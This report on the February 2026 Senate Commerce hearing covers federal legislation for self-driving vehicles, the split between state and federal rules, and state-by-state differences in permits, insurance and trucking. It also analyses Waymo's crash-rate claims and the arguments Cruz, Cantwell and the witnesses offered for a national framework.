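# The push for a federal self-driving vehicle law at the February 2026 Senate Commerce hearing

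## The February 2026 hearing and who regulates self-driving cars in the United States

On February 4, 2026, the US Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation held a hearing on whether Congress should write one national set of rules for self-driving vehicles. No such law exists. Federal regulators set standards for how manufacturers build cars, and the states decide who may drive and on what terms. A company that wants to run cars without drivers has to satisfy both the federal regulators and each state where it operates. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, titled the hearing "Hit the Road, Mac: The Future of Self-Driving Cars". *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026), the committee's announcement of the hearing, attributed the technology's slow adoption to a "patchwork" of state laws, a term advocates of a federal law use for the differences between states' rules.

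Three of the four witnesses came from the industry. Lars Moravy runs vehicle engineering at Tesla. Mauricio Peña is chief safety officer of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Jeff Farrah heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Waymo, Uber, Ford and the self-driving truck developer Aurora, but not Tesla. The fourth witness, Bryant Walker Smith, teaches law at the University of South Carolina.

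The industry witnesses all asked for a federal framework and updated vehicle standards. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Moravy wanted a consistent path across all 50 states. Peña's proposals in *Written Testimony* (2026) included requiring manufacturers to document why their systems are safe and creating a national repository of crash data. Smith, in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), also wanted the federal government to do more, but thought that giving the Department of Transportation work and money would be "far more helpful than telling states what not to do". Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, took a similar position. In *Sen. Cantwell Opening Statement* (2026), she offered to work with Cruz on a new approach if it came with a well-staffed regulator, and in her questions she insisted that companies remain liable for harm.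 Medill on the Hill, a student news service at Northwestern University, reported that lawmakers of both parties favored federal rules. They disagreed over how much state law a federal statute should displace (preemption) and what obligations companies should accept in return.

### Levels of automation

An autonomous vehicle (AV) performs the whole driving task, and no one is expected to supervise it while it drives. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do the driving. Many cars on sale can steer and brake for long stretches but are not AVs. Companies and regulators distinguish the two using a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body.

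| SAE level | What the system does | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives, with help | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed together | Supervises at all times | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3 | Drives in limited conditions | Takes over when the system reaches its limits | A few passenger cars since 2021 |
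| 4 | Drives within set conditions and needs no human fallback there | Rides | Waymo's robotaxis |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Rides | None on the market |

Only Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems. The manufacturer assigns the level based on how it designed the system to divide the driving between person and machine, so a higher level does not necessarily mean better driving.

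*Testimony of Lars Moravy* (Moravy, 2026) classifies Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which the company offers to ordinary car owners, as Level 2, and the "Unsupervised" software behind Tesla's Robotaxi service as Level 4. Waymo's public service is entirely Level 4. At the time of the hearing, it ran with nobody behind the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. A Level 4 system works only inside its operational design domain, meaning the places, weather, times and road types for which its makers designed it.

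A good Level 2 system and a Level 4 system may feel much alike to a passenger, but the difference matters when something goes wrong. At Level 2, a licensed person is driving, and the traffic code applies to that person. Because nobody in the car is driving at Level 4, the law has to apply to someone else. Smith told the senators that these vehicles do have drivers, namely the companies that develop and deploy them.

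Speakers at the hearing used data on driver-assistance systems as evidence both for and against the safety of self-driving cars. Cantwell cited a 2024 federal report that linked Tesla's Autopilot to hundreds of crashes, at least 13 of them fatal. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that needs human supervision, as she pointed out, so its record is poor evidence about a Waymo. Moravy offered the collision rates of cars with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) engaged as a sign of what full autonomy would achieve, although those rates measure the software and a supervising human together. Cruz made the same inference when he cited an insurer's discount for miles driven with the Tesla system on.

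The line also determines what a new statute would cover. The main House bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would regulate systems from Level 3 upward. Brooks (2026), who testified to a House subcommittee in January for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that this "would federalize the Level 2 Loophole", through which companies such as Tesla deploy partial automation without adequate checks that the driver is paying attention. At the Senate hearing, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that the name "Full Self-Driving" misleads buyers of a system that they must supervise, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*.

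### The vehicle is federal, the driver belongs to the states

American law has long divided road safety between regulating vehicles and regulating drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, regulates vehicles. Under the 1966 Motor Vehicle Safety Act, it writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), binding rules for parts such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts and airbags. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles' compliance. Unlike the Federal Aviation Administration, which approves aircraft designs, NHTSA does not approve models before they go on sale.

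NHTSA exercises most of its power after vehicles are on the road. It can open an investigation, which generally takes 4 to 18 months, and require a recall if it finds a safety defect or a breach of a standard. The manufacturer must then notify owners and pay for the remedy, according to *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. For automated vehicles, the remedy is sometimes an over-the-air software update. Waymo recalled 444 vehicles this way in February 2024 because of a software error.

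States license drivers, register and inspect vehicles, write and enforce traffic law, and set the rules on insurance and liability. Where a federal safety standard "is in effect", federal law lets a state keep its own standard for the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only if the two are identical.

That condition matters a good deal because NHTSA has written hardly any standards for automated driving. The Congressional Research Service found that by March 2026 the agency had finished one rule on the subject, a 2022 revision of its crash-protection standards to fit vehicles with an ADS. Ten other rulemakings were pending, including one from 2020 that would create a framework for judging the safety of the driving system itself. NHTSA was still analyzing the comments on that one.

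Most Level 4 vehicles so far have kept their steering wheels and pedals, so they meet the federal standards the same way as any other car. No federal standard measures how well the software drives. Whether such a car may carry passengers, and whether the company needs a permit first, depends on the state. As of February 2026, 43 states had enacted some law on automated vehicles. Farrah (2026), in *Testimony of Jeff Farrah*, counted 26 with statutes on deployment.

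The old division works as long as driver and vehicle are separate. When a person drives past a stopped school bus, the state can ticket the driver, and nobody assumes the car is defective. When software does the driving, the same act still breaks state traffic law, but it also points to a design fault that every vehicle with that software may share. Waymo's robotaxis failed to yield to school buses in Austin more than two dozen times, Medill on the Hill reported, and senators asked Peña about it. He said Waymo was working with the school district to collect data on lighting patterns and was incorporating what it learned into its systems. According to Smith, local officials want to know how they can hold a company accountable for the everyday violations that earn other drivers a ticket.

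Smith gave another example in which federal power extends into matters that states have usually handled. A car with worn-out parts or an unbelted passenger is not necessarily defective under federal law, but an ADS that drives it could be, because a competent driver would refuse to. By this reasoning, NHTSA would gain some authority over maintenance and seat belt use for the life of the vehicle. State power also extends into federal matters, because a state that checks whether a system is fit to drive, as it would check a teenager applying for a license, ends up testing the vehicle's performance.

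A death in Arizona showed how responsibility can fall between federal and state regulators. In March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her correctly or predicted her path, and the operator in the driver's seat was looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, the independent federal body that investigates major accidents, found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* (2021). The board also faulted Uber's safety culture and Arizona's transportation department, which had supervised the testing too little. It criticized NHTSA for giving developers too little guidance and for making safety self-assessments voluntary, with no process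 for evaluating them.

Federal and state governments also have different powers in an emergency. NHTSA acts on defects mainly through the manufacturer, while Smith stressed that the states are the ones that can order an unsafe vehicle or driver off the road. Any federal law that changes the division of authority has to settle who keeps that power.

### Trucks have a second federal regulator

For commercial trucks in interstate traffic, the federal government regulates the driver as well as the vehicle. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), a sister agency of NHTSA, sets rules on working hours, drug testing, commercial licenses and physical fitness. Existing federal rules for these trucks also cover registration and inspection, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Developers of self-driving trucks therefore have to work out how federal driver rules apply when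 no one is in the cab, a question that robotaxi companies mostly do not face.

Farrah asked Congress to write into statute a 2018 Department of Transportation interpretation that the FMCSA's rules do not assume a human driver, and that requirements that only make sense for a human do not apply when the truck needs no driver. Some rules do not fit this interpretation. One requires warning devices on the roadway around a stopped truck, which someone has to get out and place. In October 2025 the FMCSA issued a waiver that allows beacons on the cab instead, and Farrah wanted Congress to make that permanent.

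Concerns about driverless trucks also affect the politics of passenger cars. The Teamsters, the union that represents many truck drivers, had fought the House proposals in January. Cantwell called the fear that a new law would let very large driverless trucks onto the highways "the real crux of the issue".

### Why Cruz wanted the highway bill

About every five years, Congress renews the federal programs for highways, transit and road safety in a single act, the surface transportation reauthorization. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Surface Transportation Reauthorization* (2026), the last one, the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021, covered fiscal years 2022 to 2026, ending on September 30, 2026. Cruz wanted to put the AV rules into the next one. "Surface reauthorization is the moment for Congress to act", he said in his opening statement, published in the Senate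 Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*. Peña and Farrah endorsed the plan in their testimony.

Senate procedure makes it attractive to put AV provisions in a reauthorization of road funding. A standalone bill needs either the consent of every senator or cloture, a slow process that takes 60 votes to end debate. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Bills Stuck in Park Until 2018* attributed an earlier AV bill's difficulties to this procedure, despite the bill's bipartisan support. A reauthorization needs the votes too, but every state depends on the road money, so Congress has a strong reason to pass one eventually, along with any AV provisions in it. Earlier reauthorizations included modest AV provisions. The 2015 act ordered a review of federal AV policy and created a grant program, and the 2021 act added grants for local demonstration projects.

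The Eno Center for Transportation reported that Cantwell disagreed with using the reauthorization for AV policy. In the transcript she is less definite, saying she did not know whether it was "the appropriate place". She had just called the highway bill her number one priority for the committee, which gave her reason to be wary of adding a dispute over state powers and trucking jobs to it, although she did not put the objection in those words. *Cruz Advocates for National Autonomous Framework*, a report in the trade newspaper Transport Topics, interpreted her remarks as suggesting that another bill might be a better place for AV policy.

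### The bills that failed, 2017 to 2021

By then Congress had been trying to pass a self-driving vehicle law for nearly a decade. The first attempt was the SELF DRIVE Act of 2017, which the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved 54 to 0 and the full House passed by voice vote on September 6 of that year. The bill would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of highly automated vehicles unless their rules were identical to federal law. It would also have allowed many more vehicles on the road that don't meet every federal standard. NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer per year, and the bill would have raised that limit to 25,000 in the first year and 100,000 by the third.

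The Senate's version, the AV START Act, came from John Thune, a South Dakota Republican who then chaired the Commerce Committee, and Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat. It would have capped exemptions at 80,000 per manufacturer. The committee approved it unanimously and sent it to the full Senate in November 2017, but it advanced no further.

The objections concerned what would replace state rules. Both bills would have required companies to report on how they handled safety, but the Congressional Research Service noted that neither required NHTSA to create a way to assess whether the vehicles met a minimum level of safety. Under the Senate bill, preemption would have lasted until NHTSA wrote its own standards. Until then, no government would have had a binding rule on how well the systems had to drive, though NHTSA could still have ordered recalls. Morning Consult's *Self-Driving Legislation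 Sputters in 2018, and 2019 Prospects Aren’t Much Better* (2018) reported a similar objection from critics, who said the measure lacked an enforceable federal safety framework.

On March 14, 2018, five Democratic senators, including Markey and Dianne Feinstein of California, wrote to Thune and Peters with concerns about preemption, exemptions and cybersecurity. The Uber crash in Tempe happened four days later. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favored the bill, reported that the National Governors Association and the League of Cities worried about losing their usual authority over traffic and road safety. Trial lawyers also mobilized, concerned about whether injured people could still sue. In December 2018, committee staff tried to address that concern with a new draft that would have left liability under state law untouched and limited the use of arbitration, in which a private arbitrator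 replaces the court, in cases of death or injury. Supply Chain Dive (2018) reported that the lawyers' association opposed that draft too.

The bill's backers had already tried the method that Cruz would propose in 2026, attaching AV START to must-pass spending and reauthorization bills. They made several attempts and all failed, according to Gardner Business Media's *Hope Fades for U.S. Autonomous-Vehicle Law*. Some lobbyists hoped the midterm elections would help, telling Axios (*Breaking the logjam in Congress over self-driving cars*, 2018) that Senate Republicans might prefer a compromise to starting over if Democrats won the House. Democrats did win, but the Senate still ran out of time. House Republican leaders blamed partisanship, which explains only part of the failure. Attaching a proposal to a must-pass bill avoids the shortage of floor time, but senators who oppose the proposal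 can still object to its inclusion.

Thune and Peters tried again in the spring of 2021 with a draft amendment to the Endless Frontier Act, a science funding bill of about $100 billion that lawmakers had framed as an answer to China. The amendment would have allowed each manufacturer 15,000 exempt vehicles at first, rising to 80,000 within three years, the South China Morning Post (2021) reported. Thune said that agreement between the parties "collapsed when special interests expressed their opposition" (Office of Sen. John Thune, 2021), and elsewhere he named those interests as the Teamsters and the trial lawyers.

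Cantwell, who chaired the committee at the time, gave a different account in *US push for self-driving vehicles faces union and lawyers opposition*, a 2021 Reuters story. She pointed to repeated crashes of Teslas on Autopilot and called the remaining issues "very thorny as it relates to legal structure". She also thought Congress could finish the legislation by the end of the year, but it did not. The infrastructure act that became law that November, the same one whose expiry gave Cruz his chance to legislate, contained no national framework for AVs.

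## How state self-driving laws differ, and what the differences cost

Advocates of a federal law complain of a "patchwork" of state laws, a term that covers three different situations. Some states have no law on self-driving vehicles. Their ordinary vehicle codes still apply, but legislators wrote those codes for cars with a person in the driver's seat, so a company cannot be sure that an empty car is legal. Other states have laws that differ but are compatible. They may require different amounts of insurance, for instance, and a company can satisfy all of them by meeting the highest requirement. State laws conflict only when one vehicle or service cannot comply with both, as when one state allows a truck with an empty cab and the next state on its route requires a licensed driver aboard.

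These problems also have different remedies. Where state law doesn't address self-driving vehicles, a company needs a law that permits them. Where state laws differ, uniform rules would save it repeated paperwork and testing. Only conflicting laws force it to stop at a state line. It matters which of these problems companies have, because the House draft of January 2026 would have barred state and local rules for any vehicle with a safety case on file at NHTSA, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026).

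### Why the counts run from 26 to 43

The number of states with AV laws depends on which kinds of law are counted. The 26 states Farrah cited in February 2026 were those with a statute on deployment, meaning regular service rather than testing. That figure fits the common description of "roughly half" the states.

*Highly automated vehicles* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, includes a table of state statutes, regulations and policies dated July 2026. It lists 28 states that allow some form of deployment, eight that allow only testing and 14 that have no specific rules. Among the 28, Louisiana's law covers only commercial vehicles, and Virginia's covers only a pilot program for driverless trucks that carry crash cushions behind highway work crews. House members have cited "over 30 state laws", which would fit a count that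 includes the eight testing states.

Other lists are longer. Tenley Smith's 2026 paper for Connecticut's legislature, *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, lists 38 states with rules on liability coverage for AVs. It includes executive orders in Illinois and Minnesota and a Connecticut statute on testing, although the IIHS table marks all three states as "none". The Congressional Research Service's count of 43 is the broadest because it includes AV laws of any kind. All of these figures are correct, but only the smaller ones indicate where a company can run a business.

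The totals also keep changing. Legislators in 25 states introduced 67 autonomous vehicle bills in 2025, according to Stateline's *With more self-driving cars on the road, states put more rules* (2025).

### Texas and California

California and Texas, the two most populous states, both allow driverless service. New rules took effect in both states in spring 2026, but they regulate the service in very different ways.

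Until then, Texas had not required companies to get state authorization before running vehicles without drivers. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, a company that carries passengers or goods without a human driver needs one from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The requirement became enforceable on May 28, 2026, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. The applicant signs a statement that each vehicle:

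- can obey traffic law
- carries a recording device
- complies with federal law
- can bring itself to a safe stop if the driving system fails
- is registered and insured.

The applicant also certifies that it has given the state's Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews who encounter the vehicle. The applicant does not submit test results. The department must approve any application that meets these requirements. It charges no fee and sets no expiry date for the approval. Robotaxi companies must also follow the state's rules for ride-hailing companies.

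The Texas DMV has limited power to take a company off the road. It can act on safety grounds when a vehicle is not in safe operating condition and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. Even then, it must notify the company and give it a reasonable period to fix the problem. If the company appeals and the state fails to hold a hearing in time, the company automatically regains its authorization. The department can, however, suspend a company immediately for failing to update its paperwork.

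California requires evidence before service begins. Under rules the state's DMV adopted on April 28, 2026, a company must test with a human driver, then without one, before applying for deployment. A car company must complete 50,000 miles at each testing stage, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for its intended use. The DMV reviews the safety case and may consult outside experts, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Robotaxi companies face separate requirements from the California Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules leave unchanged, according to Covington's *California's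 New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

The states also differ in the information they collect once the cars are in service. NHTSA already requires companies to report crashes nationwide, and Texas adds only the usual duties after a collision. California requires its own crash reports, in the federal format, and will keep requiring them even if NHTSA stops. It also collects data on system failures and on "immobilizations", when a driverless car stops in a travel lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away.

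A power outage in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed why a city might care about stopped cars as well as crashes. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. California now requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds. Those officials can declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars out. The DMV, which previously could only suspend or revoke a permit, can now also reduce a company's fleet, hours or territory. In Texas, a similar failure that hurt no one probably wouldn't affect the company's authorization, because the state's DMV says enforcement below the serious-injury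 standard is unlikely.

Texas is arguably stricter than California on traffic offenses. Its police issue the citation to the company that holds the authorization, as they would to a human driver. California police can issue a "notice of noncompliance," which the company must forward to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer saw a clear danger. The notice carries no specified penalty, according to the California State Assembly paper.

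Texas law forbids local governments to regulate the operation of automated vehicles, though they can still gather information. Austin publishes a dashboard of AV incidents, while Houston says it has none, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). California's cities gained the power to clear an area in an emergency, but the state decides who gets a permit.

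### From Arizona to New York

Arizona and Florida allow driverless service, while Massachusetts and New York still require a licensed driver in the vehicle. The table combines the July 2026 IIHS listing with Tenley Smith's insurance figures.

| State | Operation allowed | Person aboard | Minimum liability coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Deployment, by permit | Not required after the first testing stage | $5 million |
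| Texas | Deployment; authorization for commercial driverless service | Not required | Same as for other vehicles |
| Arizona | Deployment | Not required | Same as for other vehicles: $25,000 per injured person, $50,000 per crash, $15,000 for property |
| Florida | Deployment | Not required | $1 million for on-demand services, plus ordinary coverage |
| Massachusetts | Testing only | Licensed driver | Ordinary coverage plus several business policies, including a $10 million umbrella |
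| New York | Testing only | Licensed driver | $5 million per vehicle |
| Virginia | Work-zone truck pilot only | Not required in an active work zone | Not specified |

State self-driving laws can differ widely without conflicting, as the insurance rules show. Half of the 38 states on Tenley Smith's list require the same coverage for a self-driving car as for any other car, and no state sets a minimum above $10 million. A company that buys a $10 million policy can therefore meet the insurance minimum in all of them.

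The rules on who must be aboard are harder to reconcile. The IIHS table shows that Hawaii, Maryland and Vermont, like Massachusetts and New York, require a licensed driver in every automated vehicle. Arkansas requires one for the first six months of a company's operations, and Kansas for the first 12 months, with some exceptions. Even states that welcome the technology may therefore delay a driverless launch.

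Bills to broaden AV use stalled in at least eight states in 2026, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, amid union opposition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). In September, Virginia still had no driverless cars on its roads, and its legislators expected to take up the question in 2027, according to *Virginia doesn't have driverless cars yet* (Pope, 2026).

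### A Texas robotaxi company expands

Suppose a company runs driverless taxis in Dallas and wants to open in Los Angeles and New York City. It holds the Texas authorization, has filed its plan for emergency crews and meets the ride-hailing rules, but none of these entitles it to operate in the other two cities.

In Los Angeles, the company would have to put test drivers back into cars that already drive empty in Texas. After 50,000 miles it could apply for a driverless testing permit, and after another 50,000 it could apply for a deployment permit, with a safety case and at least $5 million in insurance. It would also need clearance from the utilities commission, and it could not charge passengers until it had the deployment permit. It would have to staff an emergency line whenever a car was on the road, connect its dispatch system to the city's emergency alerts and give first responders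 a two-way voice link to its staff. Its remote assistants, the employees who advise a car from a distance when its software needs help, would need training and a driver's license. A foreign license is enough, so the company could keep them overseas.

Ten cars each driving 200 miles a day would finish the testing miles for a stage in 25 days. The department's time to judge the safety case is harder to predict, because the rules are too new to show a pattern.

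New York would allow the company to test with a licensed driver in each car and $5 million in coverage per vehicle. The company could not offer the driverless service it sells in Dallas, however good its record or its safety case, so Texas and New York law conflict for that service. The car itself is less of a problem, because one equipped for California, with the recording device that Texas requires, could also drive in New York with a person at the wheel.

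This conflict keeps the company out of a market but does not disrupt its existing business, because taxis do not drive from Dallas to New York. Trucks do cross state lines, so the same legal difference is a bigger problem for freight.

### Driverless trucks at the state line

Interstate 10 runs from Texas through New Mexico and Arizona to Los Angeles. New Mexico and Arizona allow driverless operation, though New Mexico requires $5 million in insurance. Until April 2026, California excluded vehicles over 10,000 pounds from its AV program, so a truck that had driven itself across Arizona needed a human driver at the California line. California ended this conflict between state laws by lifting its ban, without any federal law.

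The new rules still take time to satisfy. A heavy truck developer must complete 500,000 miles with a driver aboard and another 500,000 without one. Ten trucks each covering 500 miles a day would need 100 days for each stage. At least 100,000 miles at each stage must be in California, but the rest can come from other states, so a company with a fleet in Texas can count miles driven there. Permits do not cover trucks carrying hazardous materials, bulk liquids, household moves or oversized loads, and other trucks face limits on local streets.

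Truck developers nonetheless welcomed the change. Kodiak said the rules provide regulatory clarity, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Aurora, which runs self-driving trucks in Texas, said it was "encouraged to see a regulatory path", according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Their reaction suggests that these companies find a demanding permit less of an obstacle than a ban, which had been the alternative.

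Teamsters California sued the state's DMV over the new rules in August 2026, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (2026). If the union wins, the handover at the state line could return.

Elsewhere, state laws are more permissive than the word "patchwork" suggests. *25 States Have Autonomous Vehicle Laws*, Farrah's 2024 essay in RealClearPolicy, described state statutes as a policy roadmap for trucks traveling from Arizona to Florida and from Texas to North Dakota. The IIHS table lists every state on the direct routes as allowing deployment. A new operator could still need a driver aboard while crossing Kansas during its first year. At the Senate hearing, Farrah asked Congress to guarantee driverless trucks the right to operate in interstate commerce, which would remove that kind of requirement.

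### Evidence on cost and delay

Farrah's testimony includes no figure for the cost of complying with different state laws, and no example of a launch that those differences delayed. It does include many other dollar figures. For example, Farrah credits Waymo with $71 million in safety-related savings in San Francisco and estimates how much autonomous trucks would lower shipping costs.

In the 2024 essay he had gone further, writing that the state statutes "have many common features, which helps avoid a patchwork quilt problem". In February 2026 he still praised the states and hoped more would pass deployment laws. His main complaint was that no state can write national standards for vehicle design and performance. That is a reasonable argument for federal rules, but it differs from the committee's claim that conflicting state laws are holding the industry back.

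The costs that state regulators have published are mostly fees. California charges $3,600 for a driverless testing permit and $70 to modify one. The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) states that the department had no evidence of an adverse impact on business and expected no manufacturer to find the fees prohibitive. It does not estimate the cost of the test miles, the emergency line or the extra reporting, which are likely to cost a company far more than the permit. The department expected to spend $2.7 million itself in the first year.

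The Texas DMV's *Proposal of New Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) went further and predicted no compliance costs at all. The estimate covers only what the department's rules added to the statute, so it leaves out insurance, recording devices and everything else the legislature itself required. The governor's office invited comments on the application rules and received none, according to Gunnels's *Proposed Title 43 Texas Administrative Code Sections 220.23, 220.26, and 220.30* (2025). The lack of comments is weak evidence that the rules impose little burden, because the department had already revised a draft after informal talks with interested parties.

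California, which has the most demanding permits, has had the most driving, while most of the states that allow deployment have had very little. Of the AV crashes reported to NHTSA since 2021, 1,352 occurred in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, and no other state reached 100. Crashes are a crude measure of activity, and cumulative totals favor the places where companies started early. California also has large cities and the developers' headquarters, so this pattern does not prove that strict rules do no harm. But it suggests that in some two dozen states something besides the law, such as the cost of vehicles or the work of preparing for a new city, is limiting expansion.

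Bryant Walker Smith used a similar observation to defend state authority. He told the senators that federalism gives companies a choice. He said some prefer California for the certainty they see there, others prefer Texas for its flexibility, and Waymo "has done both". He also compared local control to a release valve on a boiler, arguing that communities that can restrict AVs are less likely to turn against them altogether. The industry, he said, could survive "a few modern-day Mackinac Islands", a reference to the Michigan resort island that bans cars.

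Waymo's example shows that one company can satisfy both systems, but its size makes this easier. It drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, or roughly 60,000 a day, so it could complete the 50,000 miles of a testing stage in less than a day. A small developer has to spread the cost of the same safety case, emergency line and reporting system over far fewer cars. The number of companies with California permits to test with a driver has fallen from a peak of 58 to 36, which could reflect that burden, or failures and mergers in an expensive industry. Smith's argument about choice is of limited use to a company that wants to serve New York or Boston, where the state makes the choice.

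The clearest delays come from states that have not decided or were slow to decide. California released its first draft of the truck rules in August 2024 and finished them 20 months later. New York has kept the licensed-driver requirement, and Virginia has put off the question for another year. In each case companies waited for one state's permission, so identical rules in every other state would not have shortened the wait.

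## The case for acting now: road deaths, competition with China and jobs

A company that waits months for a state's permission loses time and money. Cruz argued that the public loses lives as well. He told the Senate Commerce Committee that Congress's inaction "is no longer neutral—it is unsafe". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nearly 40,000 people die on US roads each year.
2. Human error causes most crashes.
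3. AVs crash less often than human drivers.
4. The lack of a federal framework slows the spread of AVs.
5. Congress's inaction is therefore unsafe.

The conclusion also assumes, though Cruz did not say so, that the law Congress passes would put more of the safer vehicles on the road without also letting in worse ones. He gave two other reasons to act quickly: that China would take the lead if Congress did nothing, and that AVs would create American jobs.

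### Nearly 40,000 deaths a year

Cruz's figure was about right for 2024, when 39,254 people died, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*. Two months after the hearing, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) put the 2025 toll lower, at 36,640, or 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles driven, the second-lowest rate on record. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimated 7,770 deaths in the first quarter of 2026, the sixteenth quarterly fall in a row.

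Self-driving cars can have contributed almost nothing to this. Based on the 2025 figures, Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles in total by June 2026, less than a ten-thousandth of that distance. In California, where AVs drive the most, deaths rose 14% in the first half of 2026, according to the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*. The rise isn't evidence against robotaxis, because there are too few of them to noticeably change a state's total in either direction.

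Other countries have cut deaths much further, also without AVs. Smith told the senators that driving in the United States is twice as dangerous per mile as in Canada or Australia, and that he, as a South Carolinian, is ten times more likely to die in a crash than his friends in the United Kingdom. In his view, Americans are dying because the country is generally careless about road safety, and caution about AVs has little to do with it.

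A country can adopt self-driving vehicles and fix its roads too, but Cruz presented the two as alternatives. In the same speech he dismissed other safety requirements on carmakers as "expensive junk mandates that make little to no real difference". The death toll is a reason to consider every measure that would reduce it, and the international record suggests that the older measures work.

### Human error, and whose error it is

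Cruz said drunk and distracted driving were the overwhelming causes of road deaths. Farrah cited a NHTSA study in which more than 55% of the people injured or killed on the road tested positive for at least one drug, counting alcohol as a drug. He also cited a finding that 6.4% of drivers in daylight were using or looking at a handheld device, and other findings that handling a phone makes a crash two to six times as likely.

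Nobody at the hearing disputed that people drive badly, but the 55% figure is weaker evidence of this than it seems. A positive test shows that a drug was present, not that it impaired anyone or caused the crash. Canadians and Australians also make mistakes at the wheel, but fewer of them die, so the road, the speed and the vehicle must also affect how many errors are fatal.

The larger difficulty is that an AV eliminates only one driver's errors. It may make mistakes of its own, and it still shares the road with human drivers. Waymo's published crash data show the effect. By June 2026, its cars had been in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers over the same distance. For rear-end crashes, the numbers were 88 and 169, a much smaller improvement. A robotaxi can avoid hitting the car ahead, but it can do little to stop an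 inattentive driver from hitting it from behind.

### Waymo's record

Most of the evidence that AVs crash less comes from one company, Waymo, which compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas. For its own cars, it counts only miles with no human driver and takes crashes from the reports that NHTSA requires. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways. It weights the human crash rate toward the districts where its cars drive most, because busy parts of a city have more crashes per mile. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to compensate. It makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments. All its comparisons include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

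Peña told the committee in February that Waymo's cars had been in 10 times fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers over the same distance. He also claimed 12 times fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 5 times fewer injury crashes overall. He mentioned nearly 200 million driverless miles, but the comparison Waymo had published by then covered 127 million, through September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025).

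Waymo's newest figures are better still. Over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, the company reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, 82% fewer injury crashes and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. Its blog now describes the 95% reduction as "20x fewer". That figure compares about 3 serious crashes with the 58 that human drivers would have had, so three more crashes would have cut "20x" to about 10x. Standard statistical methods put the true reduction between about 85% and 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a very large improvement, and the reported reduction has stayed between 90% and 95% in successive updates as the mileage doubled.

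#### San Francisco

Farrah's testimony offered an example from one city. From March 2022 to June 2025, Waymo drove 29.88 million miles in San Francisco without a human driver. Its cars had 0.87 injury crashes per million miles, and human drivers on the city's surface streets had 8.04. Multiplying each rate by the distance gives:

- 0.87 × 29.88 = 26 injury crashes for Waymo
- 8.04 × 29.88 = 240 for human drivers covering the same miles.

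That is 214 fewer crashes, a reduction of 89%.

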